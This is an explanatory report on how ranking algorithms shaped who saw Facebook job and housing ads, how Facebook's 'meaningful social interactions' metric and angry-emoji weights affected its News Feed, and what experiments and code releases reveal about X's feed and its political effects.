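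In these tests, the budget moved the male share by a little over ten percentage points. Across job advertisements with different content, the share ranged from 15 percent for the cashier advertisement to 90 percent for the lumber jobs. This suggests that content had the larger effect for the job advertisements, though the comparison is rough because many of the jobs carry strong gender stereotypes and all the budgets were small.

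### The US settlement and the system Meta built

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of housing discrimination by the time this audit appeared in 2019. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played a role. In a separate case it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." The audit undercut both arguments. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook had also agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postal code. But Ali and colleagues point out that these limits do not address skew in delivery. If advertisers respond by choosing broader audiences, the delivery system has more influence over who sees their advertisements.

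In June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day. The department's announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, describes the suit as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta's delivery system relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a system that would reduce disparities in delivery. The settlement ended the case before a court ruled on the allegations.

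Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares two shares for each group: the group's share of the showings of one advertisement, and its share of all the advertisements shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The measure of skew is

**Variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|**

where the sum runs over the groups. If men account for half of the eligible showings but 90 percent of the delivered ones, the variance is ½(0.4 + 0.4), or 40 percent. The settlement set targets for how many housing advertisements must stay below a limit. Among those with at least 1,000 showings, 91.7 percent had to have a variance by sex of no more than 10 percent, and 81 percent had to meet the same limit for estimated race. An audience that is 60 percent male would still pass if half of the eligible showings went to men.

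The system is also a feedback loop, but it is designed to reduce a disparity. It repeatedly measures an advertisement's audience while the advertisement runs, and raises or lowers the bid by a multiplier to correct the balance. In the auction example above, a multiplier of 1.6 on the bids for women would win both of the lost auctions. Because the system responds to the audience an advertisement actually gets, it can counter skew from both predicted clicks and price.

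Imana and colleagues measured the cost of this correction by running pairs of identical advertisements with and without the system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost per person, so each advertisement reached fewer different people for the same budget. Advertisers bore the extra cost, and users saw fewer openings. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an advertisement's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which shows that the extra expense came from Meta's design and that fairness does not require it.

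Imana and colleagues also criticise the targets for counting showings rather than people, which means Meta could improve the figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same women. The targets also give an advertisement with 1,000 showings the same weight as one with a million. Finally, they allow levelling down. An advertisement that reaches 900 men and 300 women could become balanced by reaching 300 of each, which would not help any women. These weaknesses in the settlement's terms do not establish that Meta exploited every one of them.

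The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks Meta's calculations using data that Meta supplies. It does not run test advertisements, so it can do little to verify the underlying counts. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Before that date, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. *Into the Unknown* (2026), published the month before oversight was due to end, describes the system as still in operation.

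### European rulings on job advertisements

In Europe, the main complaints have been about job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness ran test advertisements in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. According to a CNN report carried by the US television station KVIA, Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. The tests led to four complaints from the Dutch rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French rights group Fondation des Femmes.

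On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification, so the complainants did not have to prove that Meta meant to exclude women. The institute relied on Dutch equal treatment law, which draws on European law, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The institute also held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

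France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect discrimination. Global Witness had brought the case with Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters (*Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

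Neither body is a court, and neither can use fines to force Meta to change its software. But their findings are more direct than the American settlement, because both bodies decided that discrimination had occurred. They applied existing equality law rather than the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules for systems that target job advertisements.

### Who controlled the delivery

An employer who asks Facebook for clicks has some responsibility for the result. Ali and colleagues chose clicks as the objective for their job advertisements, and Facebook looked for people likely to click. An employer can see the gender breakdown while an advertisement is running, and can stop the advertisement or change its picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures on their bodybuilding and cosmetics advertisements partway through the run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour. But employers cannot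 inspect the predictions or bids, and Facebook's reports gave them no breakdown by race. Some advertisers told ProPublica they were surprised to learn they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

Users had much less control. Their clicks probably helped to train the predictions, but no single user could set the objective or know how a click would affect what strangers saw. Users also could not easily discover which ads they were not being shown. Ali and colleagues point out that users could delete some of the interests Facebook had inferred, but could not correct a guess that they were uninterested in, for example, work at a lumber yard.

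Meta set the auction formula, trained the predictions and decided which objectives advertisers could choose. Its stated aim was to show people the most relevant advertisements, which benefits users and advertisers. The Variance Reduction System changed who saw housing advertisements without requiring employers, landlords or users to behave differently, which is strong evidence that Meta could control the skew. It is harder to say how much Meta could have foreseen in the early years, because there is little public record of what its staff knew. After the 2019 audit, Meta could no longer reasonably treat skewed delivery as a surprise.

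## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed

In January 2018, Facebook adopted a new measure of success, which it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), for its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the site. Auditors of Facebook's advertising had to infer from outside how the delivery system worked, but the News Feed is also described in a large set of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. More than 800 of them have been publicly available in a searchable archive since October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

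The documents need careful reading. A former employee interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* pointed out that most of them are posts and comment threads from an internal network, often written by people who had no part in the decisions they discuss. Redactions hide names and job titles, so it can be hard to tell a considered memo from a passing remark.

### What the metric counted

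Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family, and that publishers and businesses might reach fewer people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that interacting with others was better for well-being than passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal Facebook documents, describes a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

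The metric gave points to each interaction. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz on the documents, lists the point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies.) A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word condolence. Even between strangers, a significant comment was worth 9 points, the same as nine likes before the closeness multiplier.

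Staff had a little over a month to choose these weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what got people to post again, which may differ from what they found meaningful. Many people in the surveys put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text counted five times as much as a like.

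Facebook used its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric as a goal for product managers, a test for proposed changes and a basis for ranking posts. By the company's own measures, it mostly worked, slowing the fall in comments and generally raising the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell as predicted, while Metz, citing a 2019 note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. The two accounts may describe different measures or periods.

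In April 2018, Facebook staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September the company had added more video to the News Feed in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

### What Facebook's researchers found

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best on the platform. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object. But in November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and then found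 the same pattern at 13 other publishers. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story could cause both.

Political parties described a stronger effect on what they wrote. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their tone, but their accounts are still valuable evidence that people who post content adapt to the ranking, an effect that the simulations above mostly omit.

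Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 percent in 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before Facebook introduced the new metric, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the ranking and how much to the crisis. Nieman Lab (2021) summarises a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

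The evidence on reshares is firmer. Facebook's data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that removing reshares in the 2020 election experiments reduced the amount of content people saw from untrustworthy sources.

Facebook disputed journalists' conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. This is a fair objection to blaming the metric for polarisation in general, but not to the narrower finding about reshares. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that reporters had quoted selectively and that some proposed fixes had worse drawbacks than the problems. In it, he gave examples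 about vaccines and well-being but did not address what publishers and political parties had told the company about MSI.

### Does harmful content rise with predicted engagement?

Former platform staff at the Integrity Institute argue more generally that the higher a post's predicted engagement, the more likely it is to be harmful. Massachi (2022), in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, bases this on a 2018 note in which Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more, on average, with content that comes close to breaking the rules, wherever Facebook draws the line. Massachi adds that accurate predictions track actual engagement, so harmful posts should become more common towards the top of the ranking.

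The second step does not follow automatically. Suppose a platform sorts 10,000 posts into three bands by predicted engagement.

| Predicted engagement | Harmless posts | Harmful posts | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 20 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 2,900 | 75 | 2.5% |
| High | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

In this invented example, scoring the bands 1, 2 and 3 gives harmful posts an average of 1.85 and harmless ones about 1.5. Harmful posts are more engaging on average, as Zuckerberg described, but they are rarer in the top band than in the middle one, perhaps because posts about weddings and new babies fill the top band. The higher average therefore doesn't establish the claim, which needs separate evidence.

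Massachi proposes that every platform publish the share of harmful content at each level of predicted engagement. A good test would take a random sample of the posts that could have appeared in people's feeds, before any demotions, and have raters judge them without seeing their predicted engagement scores. It would need separate results for each type of harm and each country.

Meta's quarterly *Widely Viewed Content Report* covers the 20 most-viewed links, posts, pages and domains in the United States. The company also estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. In written answers to a US Senate committee, Meta (2023) put this at about 0.02 percent for hate speech in the third quarter of 2022. That figure describes the feed after removals and demotions, and it excludes material that comes close to breaking the rules. Prevalence could therefore be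 low whether or not Massachi's claim is true.

### How a change reached the feed

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the fullest account of how Facebook launched new models, based on interviews with current and former staff. Engineers across the company could train models on a shared platform, and by mid-2016 they had trained more than a million. Teams A/B tested each new model to measure its effect on likes, comments and shares. They discarded any model that reduced engagement too much, then launched the rest and kept monitoring them. They used this process both for models that ordered posts and for models that caught rule-breaking content.

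Hao also reports that performance reviews and pay depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance from above. A senator asked Meta for a list of the metrics behind pay and performance. Meta did not provide one, but told the Senate that its evaluation of staff was "holistic" and that the goals included safety and the prevalence of objectionable content as well as engagement. It added that many proposed changes go through an "Integrity Review" before launch.

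At Facebook, engagement could influence the design of a safety measure without preventing its release. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad and demote them. The first version reduced objectionable content but also reduced sessions. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but kept sessions steady, and the company approved it. A spokesman responded that Facebook had never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

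Another proposal concerned "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system expected people to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed this boost for civic and health content, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false material. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed removing it more widely. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Removing a boost designed to increase MSI is likely to lower MSI, so under this condition Facebook would judge the correction by the measure it was meant to correct. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

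Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the company also dropped some changes for political reasons, which Facebook denied.

### The angry reaction

The best-documented reversal concerns the weight of the anger emoji, which Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced through the documents for the Washington Post in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

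| Period | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the headline because Facebook had given every emoji the same extra weight, not just the angry one. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week in a 2020 document, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji, angry reactions would have made up under 2 percent of the three reactions' combined points. The data scientists were worried because they had found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic posts and false health claims, so the extra weight helped those posts in particular.

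A staff member had suggested early on that favouring controversial posts might increase spam and abuse. In July 2019, employees proposed cutting the weights of the reactions most common on toxic posts, but the company dropped the worldwide change at the last minute. A similar proposal failed later that year. By the summer of 2020, staff were choosing between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for the anger reaction, and consulted the communications department about which would be easier to defend in public.

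Facebook set the weight to zero more than a year after the first proposal. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change, despite fears that engagement would fall. The press account does not give the size of these effects, and Facebook adjusted other weights at around the same time.

### Many teams and one score

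No single team decided how much misinformation or hostility the feed would contain. Hao found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems so that they spread less misinformation. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook divided this work among teams with the relevant expertise. These teams' changes all affected the same ranking score, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the score had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. As one employee put it, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." A demotion that halved the score would bury an ordinary post, but a post at a billion would have to be halved about 21 times to fall to the average.

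Senior managers nevertheless had a good deal of control over the result, since they chose meaningful social interactions (MSI) as the goal and could overrule its effects. A few days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets soon became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but executives said they had always meant it to be temporary.

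Meta's later policy of reducing the visibility of news and politics had a larger effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examines 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024, while the policy was in place, reactions to news fell by about 78 percent, while reactions to 21 other pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news began to recover, especially for low-quality sources. Reactions are only a proxy for views, but the publishers had not cut back their posting, so the ranking is the most likely cause of the fall.

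Managers also had some warning of the side effects before they adopted MSI. Hao cites an internal presentation from 2016 which found that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of joins to extremist groups. Managers could not have predicted from this finding how giving a comment 30 points would affect Polish politics, but they had reason to measure hostility as closely as they measured comments.

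### The ranking failure of 2022

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report obtained by The Verge (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022). The ranking system had stopped properly demoting posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly marked as spreading falsehoods, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The surge faded after a few weeks but returned several times before engineers fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

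According to the report's estimate, the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", which does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that a software bug had disrupted demotions five times but described the effects as small and temporary. He also said that demotions affect only a "very small" number of posts. Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that Meta gave no data to support this, and that the public still did not know how many posts had benefited or how many extra views they had received.

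The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years, so a short test when it was introduced could easily have missed it. Once the effect appeared, the engineers could see it in their metrics, but they needed about five months to find and fix the cause.

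## X's feed: what it promotes and what it does to users' views

Facebook's internal documents describe what the company measured in its feed, but outsiders could not use them to test the feed themselves. X, called Twitter until July 2023, is easier to study because its users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In 2023, two academic teams used this choice to study the ranking without the company's help. One team compared the contents of the two feeds, and the other measured how several weeks on each feed affected people's political views.

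### What the ranking added

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed together in random order. Both sets came from the same person's account, so differences between people could not distort the comparison.

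Twitter's ranking in this period predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The table shows the ranking's effects compared with the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
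| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

In the ranked feed, 62 percent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Hostility towards opponents appeared in 46 percent and 38 percent respectively. The ranking made the feed angrier, but users would have seen much of the anger anyway from accounts they followed.

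Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked tweets, as well as more happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test rankings for their effect on whether users come back. The ranking also raised the share of political tweets that came from the other political side from 11 to 16 percent, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48 to 50 percent. Despite this extra contact, the ranked tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side.

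Readers can misjudge an author's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the tweets, and got similar results. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Participants rated tweets one by one, whereas ordinary users scroll past most of them. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the ranking can affect it too. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors may learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. The comparison may therefore understate the ranking's long-run effect.

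### What users said they wanted

At least for politics, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than unranked ones overall, and ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower.

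The researchers then simulated a feed based on these answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, and they broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, less partisanship and fewer attacks on opponents.

The simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who choose their posts deliberately may therefore create an echo chamber, where they mostly see views they already hold. This problem may be specific to politics, since Agan and colleagues found in an earlier study of Facebook that ranking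 by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

Users rated each tweet by choosing one of only three answers, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues removed much of this drawback by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Attacks became much less common, and the share of own-side content did not rise. The selected tweets were still rated just as highly, because the rule only chose between tweets that users had rated equally. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had already picked about half of those for engagement. A platform could draw on far more, perhaps including civil posts from the other side.

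### Switching the algorithm on and off

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting changes in opinion (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

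Before the study, 76 percent of these people had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24 percent the chronological one. Assigning feeds at random therefore let the study measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on for people used to the chronological feed and the effect of switching it off for the others.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
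| Prioritise issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Use X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follow a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on everything except following activists, where the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold. None of the effects of switching it off was significant. The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime, and the average for that row rose from 37.8 to 42.5 percent.

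Among the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the policy and current events questions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This is good evidence that the effect existed, but the sample was too small to estimate its size precisely. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, calculated from the published figures. This estimate is more precise because it comes from 3,759 people, and the researchers would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

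Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel about their own party and about the other one. Republicans and Independents seem to have accounted for most of the change in views, while Democrats' opinions barely moved. The algorithm apparently had more effect on people already open to conservative arguments, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

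### How followed accounts keep the effect alive

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants and used a language model to classify them.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
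| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

X's algorithmic feed amplified conservative content compared with the chronological feed. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of the political posts that Democrats saw, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and Independents. The algorithmic feed still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

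The algorithm also showed people accounts they did not yet follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts. This finding rests on small numbers, because only about half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed. The 3.7-point rise in the table amounts to roughly ten extra people in a group of about 280.

Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts also appear in their chronological feed. To check this, Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm and people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group, an increase of 60 percent, though the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 15 points. There was no such difference before the experiment.

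This would explain why switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect. A long-time user who moves to the chronological feed no longer sees the algorithm's selections, but still follows the accounts it introduced. The feedback loop operates through the list of accounts the user follows, so it does not depend on retraining the model.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off, so they did not observe the same people's opinions persisting. Opinions may also fade slowly whatever appears in the feed. People who chose a chronological feed were also slightly older and better educated than the others and read more news on X. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

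### The null results from Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In related experiments on Facebook, they removed reshares from some users' feeds and reduced posts from like-minded sources in others, and again detected no effect on political attitudes.

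These results support a broader argument that critics overstate the harm done by algorithms, and that people mostly see partisan material because they want it. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube finding that users often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through the recommendations critics had blamed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations have found little evidence of filter bubbles. Earlier work on Facebook found that the accounts people follow largely determine what they see.

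The X experiment weakens one step in this argument. If an algorithm influences whom people follow, researchers who count follows and subscriptions only as free choices will underestimate its effect. But the experiment supports other parts of the argument, since polarisation did not change, most of the political content in both feeds was liberal, and Democrats' views hardly shifted.

The X and Meta experiments conflict less than they appear to. Both teams moved people from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and neither found a change in attitudes. The X team found an effect when it moved people from a chronological feed to a ranked one, which the Meta team did not test. The two teams also agree about polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy priorities and events in the news, and opinions on these may change more easily than party loyalty.

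The X result does not show that Facebook's algorithm had a similar hidden effect. Testing for one would require people who had never used Facebook's ranked feed or had avoided it for a long time. The platforms also differ. In 2023, X's ranking cut posts from news organisations by more than half, while in 2020 Facebook's reduced the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Facebook also gave more weight to the quality of news publishers just after the election, which may have made its ordinary feed less partisan than usual during part of the experiment.

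Milli and colleagues' finding that tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents is compatible with the null results on polarisation. They asked about feelings immediately after each tweet, while the longer experiments asked about the parties in general after weeks of use. A tweet can irritate someone briefly without affecting their survey answers a month later. An experiment that moved hostile posts up or down within X's feed did change affective polarisation, so these attitudes are not completely fixed.

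All of these experiments would also miss any effect that ranking has on what people write. Some political parties told Facebook that they wrote angrier posts because its ranking promoted such posts. If parties do this, both groups in an experiment see the angrier posts, so the difference between the groups can be small even if politics as a whole has become more hostile.

### Engagement and the owner's choices

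Gauthier and colleagues compared X's entire algorithm with a chronological feed, so they could not tell which part of the algorithm produced the conservative slant. Engagement optimisation is one possible cause. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. But the company also makes choices unrelated to users' predicted reactions, and Gauthier and colleagues list the owner's preferences among the factors their results depend on.

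Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment began, and he endorsed Trump about a year later. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners, so Musk's ownership cannot be the whole explanation for the slant in 2023. That study can't show how much of the slant came from changes after the sale.

The treatment of news is another possible cause. Conservative posts gained about 1.9 percentage points more than liberal ones from the algorithm. Among posts from news outlets, liberal ones fell by 4.8 points and conservative ones by 1.8, a difference of 3 points. Demoting all news could therefore account for the whole gap, because more of the news in these feeds was liberal. If the ranking did demote news, the experiment cannot show whether this happened because news posts draw few replies or because somebody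 at the company decided to demote them.

At least one deliberate boost existed at the time. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark, by 4 for users who followed the author and by 2 for those who did not. If conservatives bought the checkmark more often than liberals, this rule would have favoured conservative posts even if both groups' posts were equally engaging. To separate the effect of deliberate boosts from that of engagement optimisation, X would have to compare its full ranking with a version that used only predicted engagement.

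### What X removed from its ranking

Twitter first published part of its ranking code on March 31, 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the code "highly redacted" and incomplete, but found no sign that it was fake. Messing, whom Bekavac and Mayer cite, reported that one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author reacted to the reply. The weights had already changed once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* soon after the release.

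In that system, engineers chose hundreds of facts, called hand-engineered features, for the model to consider, such as whether a post had a picture and how many followers its author had. On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish a new algorithm within a week and to update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X adapted the new ranking model, Phoenix, from its language model Grok. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and it makes predictions from the sequence of posts a user has liked, answered, shared or otherwise interacted with.

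X's ranking involves many human decisions, including the weighted sum and the adjustments X makes to it. X states in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb), but this describes how the model predicts reactions, not the whole ranking. Filters also remove old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words, while separate classifiers look for spam and breaches of X's rules.

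In discussions of this code, "weights" can mean either the few dozen ranking weights that people set, such as the points for a reply, or the far more numerous model weights that a neural network learns from data. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that the January release omitted the ranking weights, so a reader could learn that a block counted against a post but not by how much.

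The August 2026 release, which added the ranking weights, also made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the points for a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. In the earlier comparison, the political taunt beat the holiday photograph by 0.026, but it would have won by 0.28 with the old reply weight and everything else unchanged. X therefore greatly reduced one incentive to start quarrels, although Mick reports that by December a reply between two users who followed each other was worth 20 points.

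Both academic studies predate this system, so their figures do not describe the present feed. The feed can still influence users through the accounts they follow, and X's scoring may even encourage this. Following the author is one of the fifteen actions in the May documentation, so a post can rank higher because the user is likely to follow its author. Once the user does, X stops multiplying that author's scores by 0.75, which makes them one-third higher for the same predictions. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment to measure how much this affects political views.

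### What the public code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer examined the version of the code that X released in 2025, before Phoenix became the centre of the system, to find out how much outsiders can learn from such releases. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. At 13 points they could trace no further because the code relied on something X had not published, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. The public files set all 30 ranking weights to zero, and the real values were stored elsewhere. They also found 36 references to settings in code that no longer ran, which could be mistaken for parts of the live system.

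By then, the running code no longer contained explicit boosts for paid accounts. But the ranking model still received each author's verification status as an input, and the auditors could not tell whether this raised or lowered a score. The effect of an explicit rule may therefore remain after the rule is removed. A model trained on people's reactions to posts that a rule once promoted could also learn to favour the same authors.

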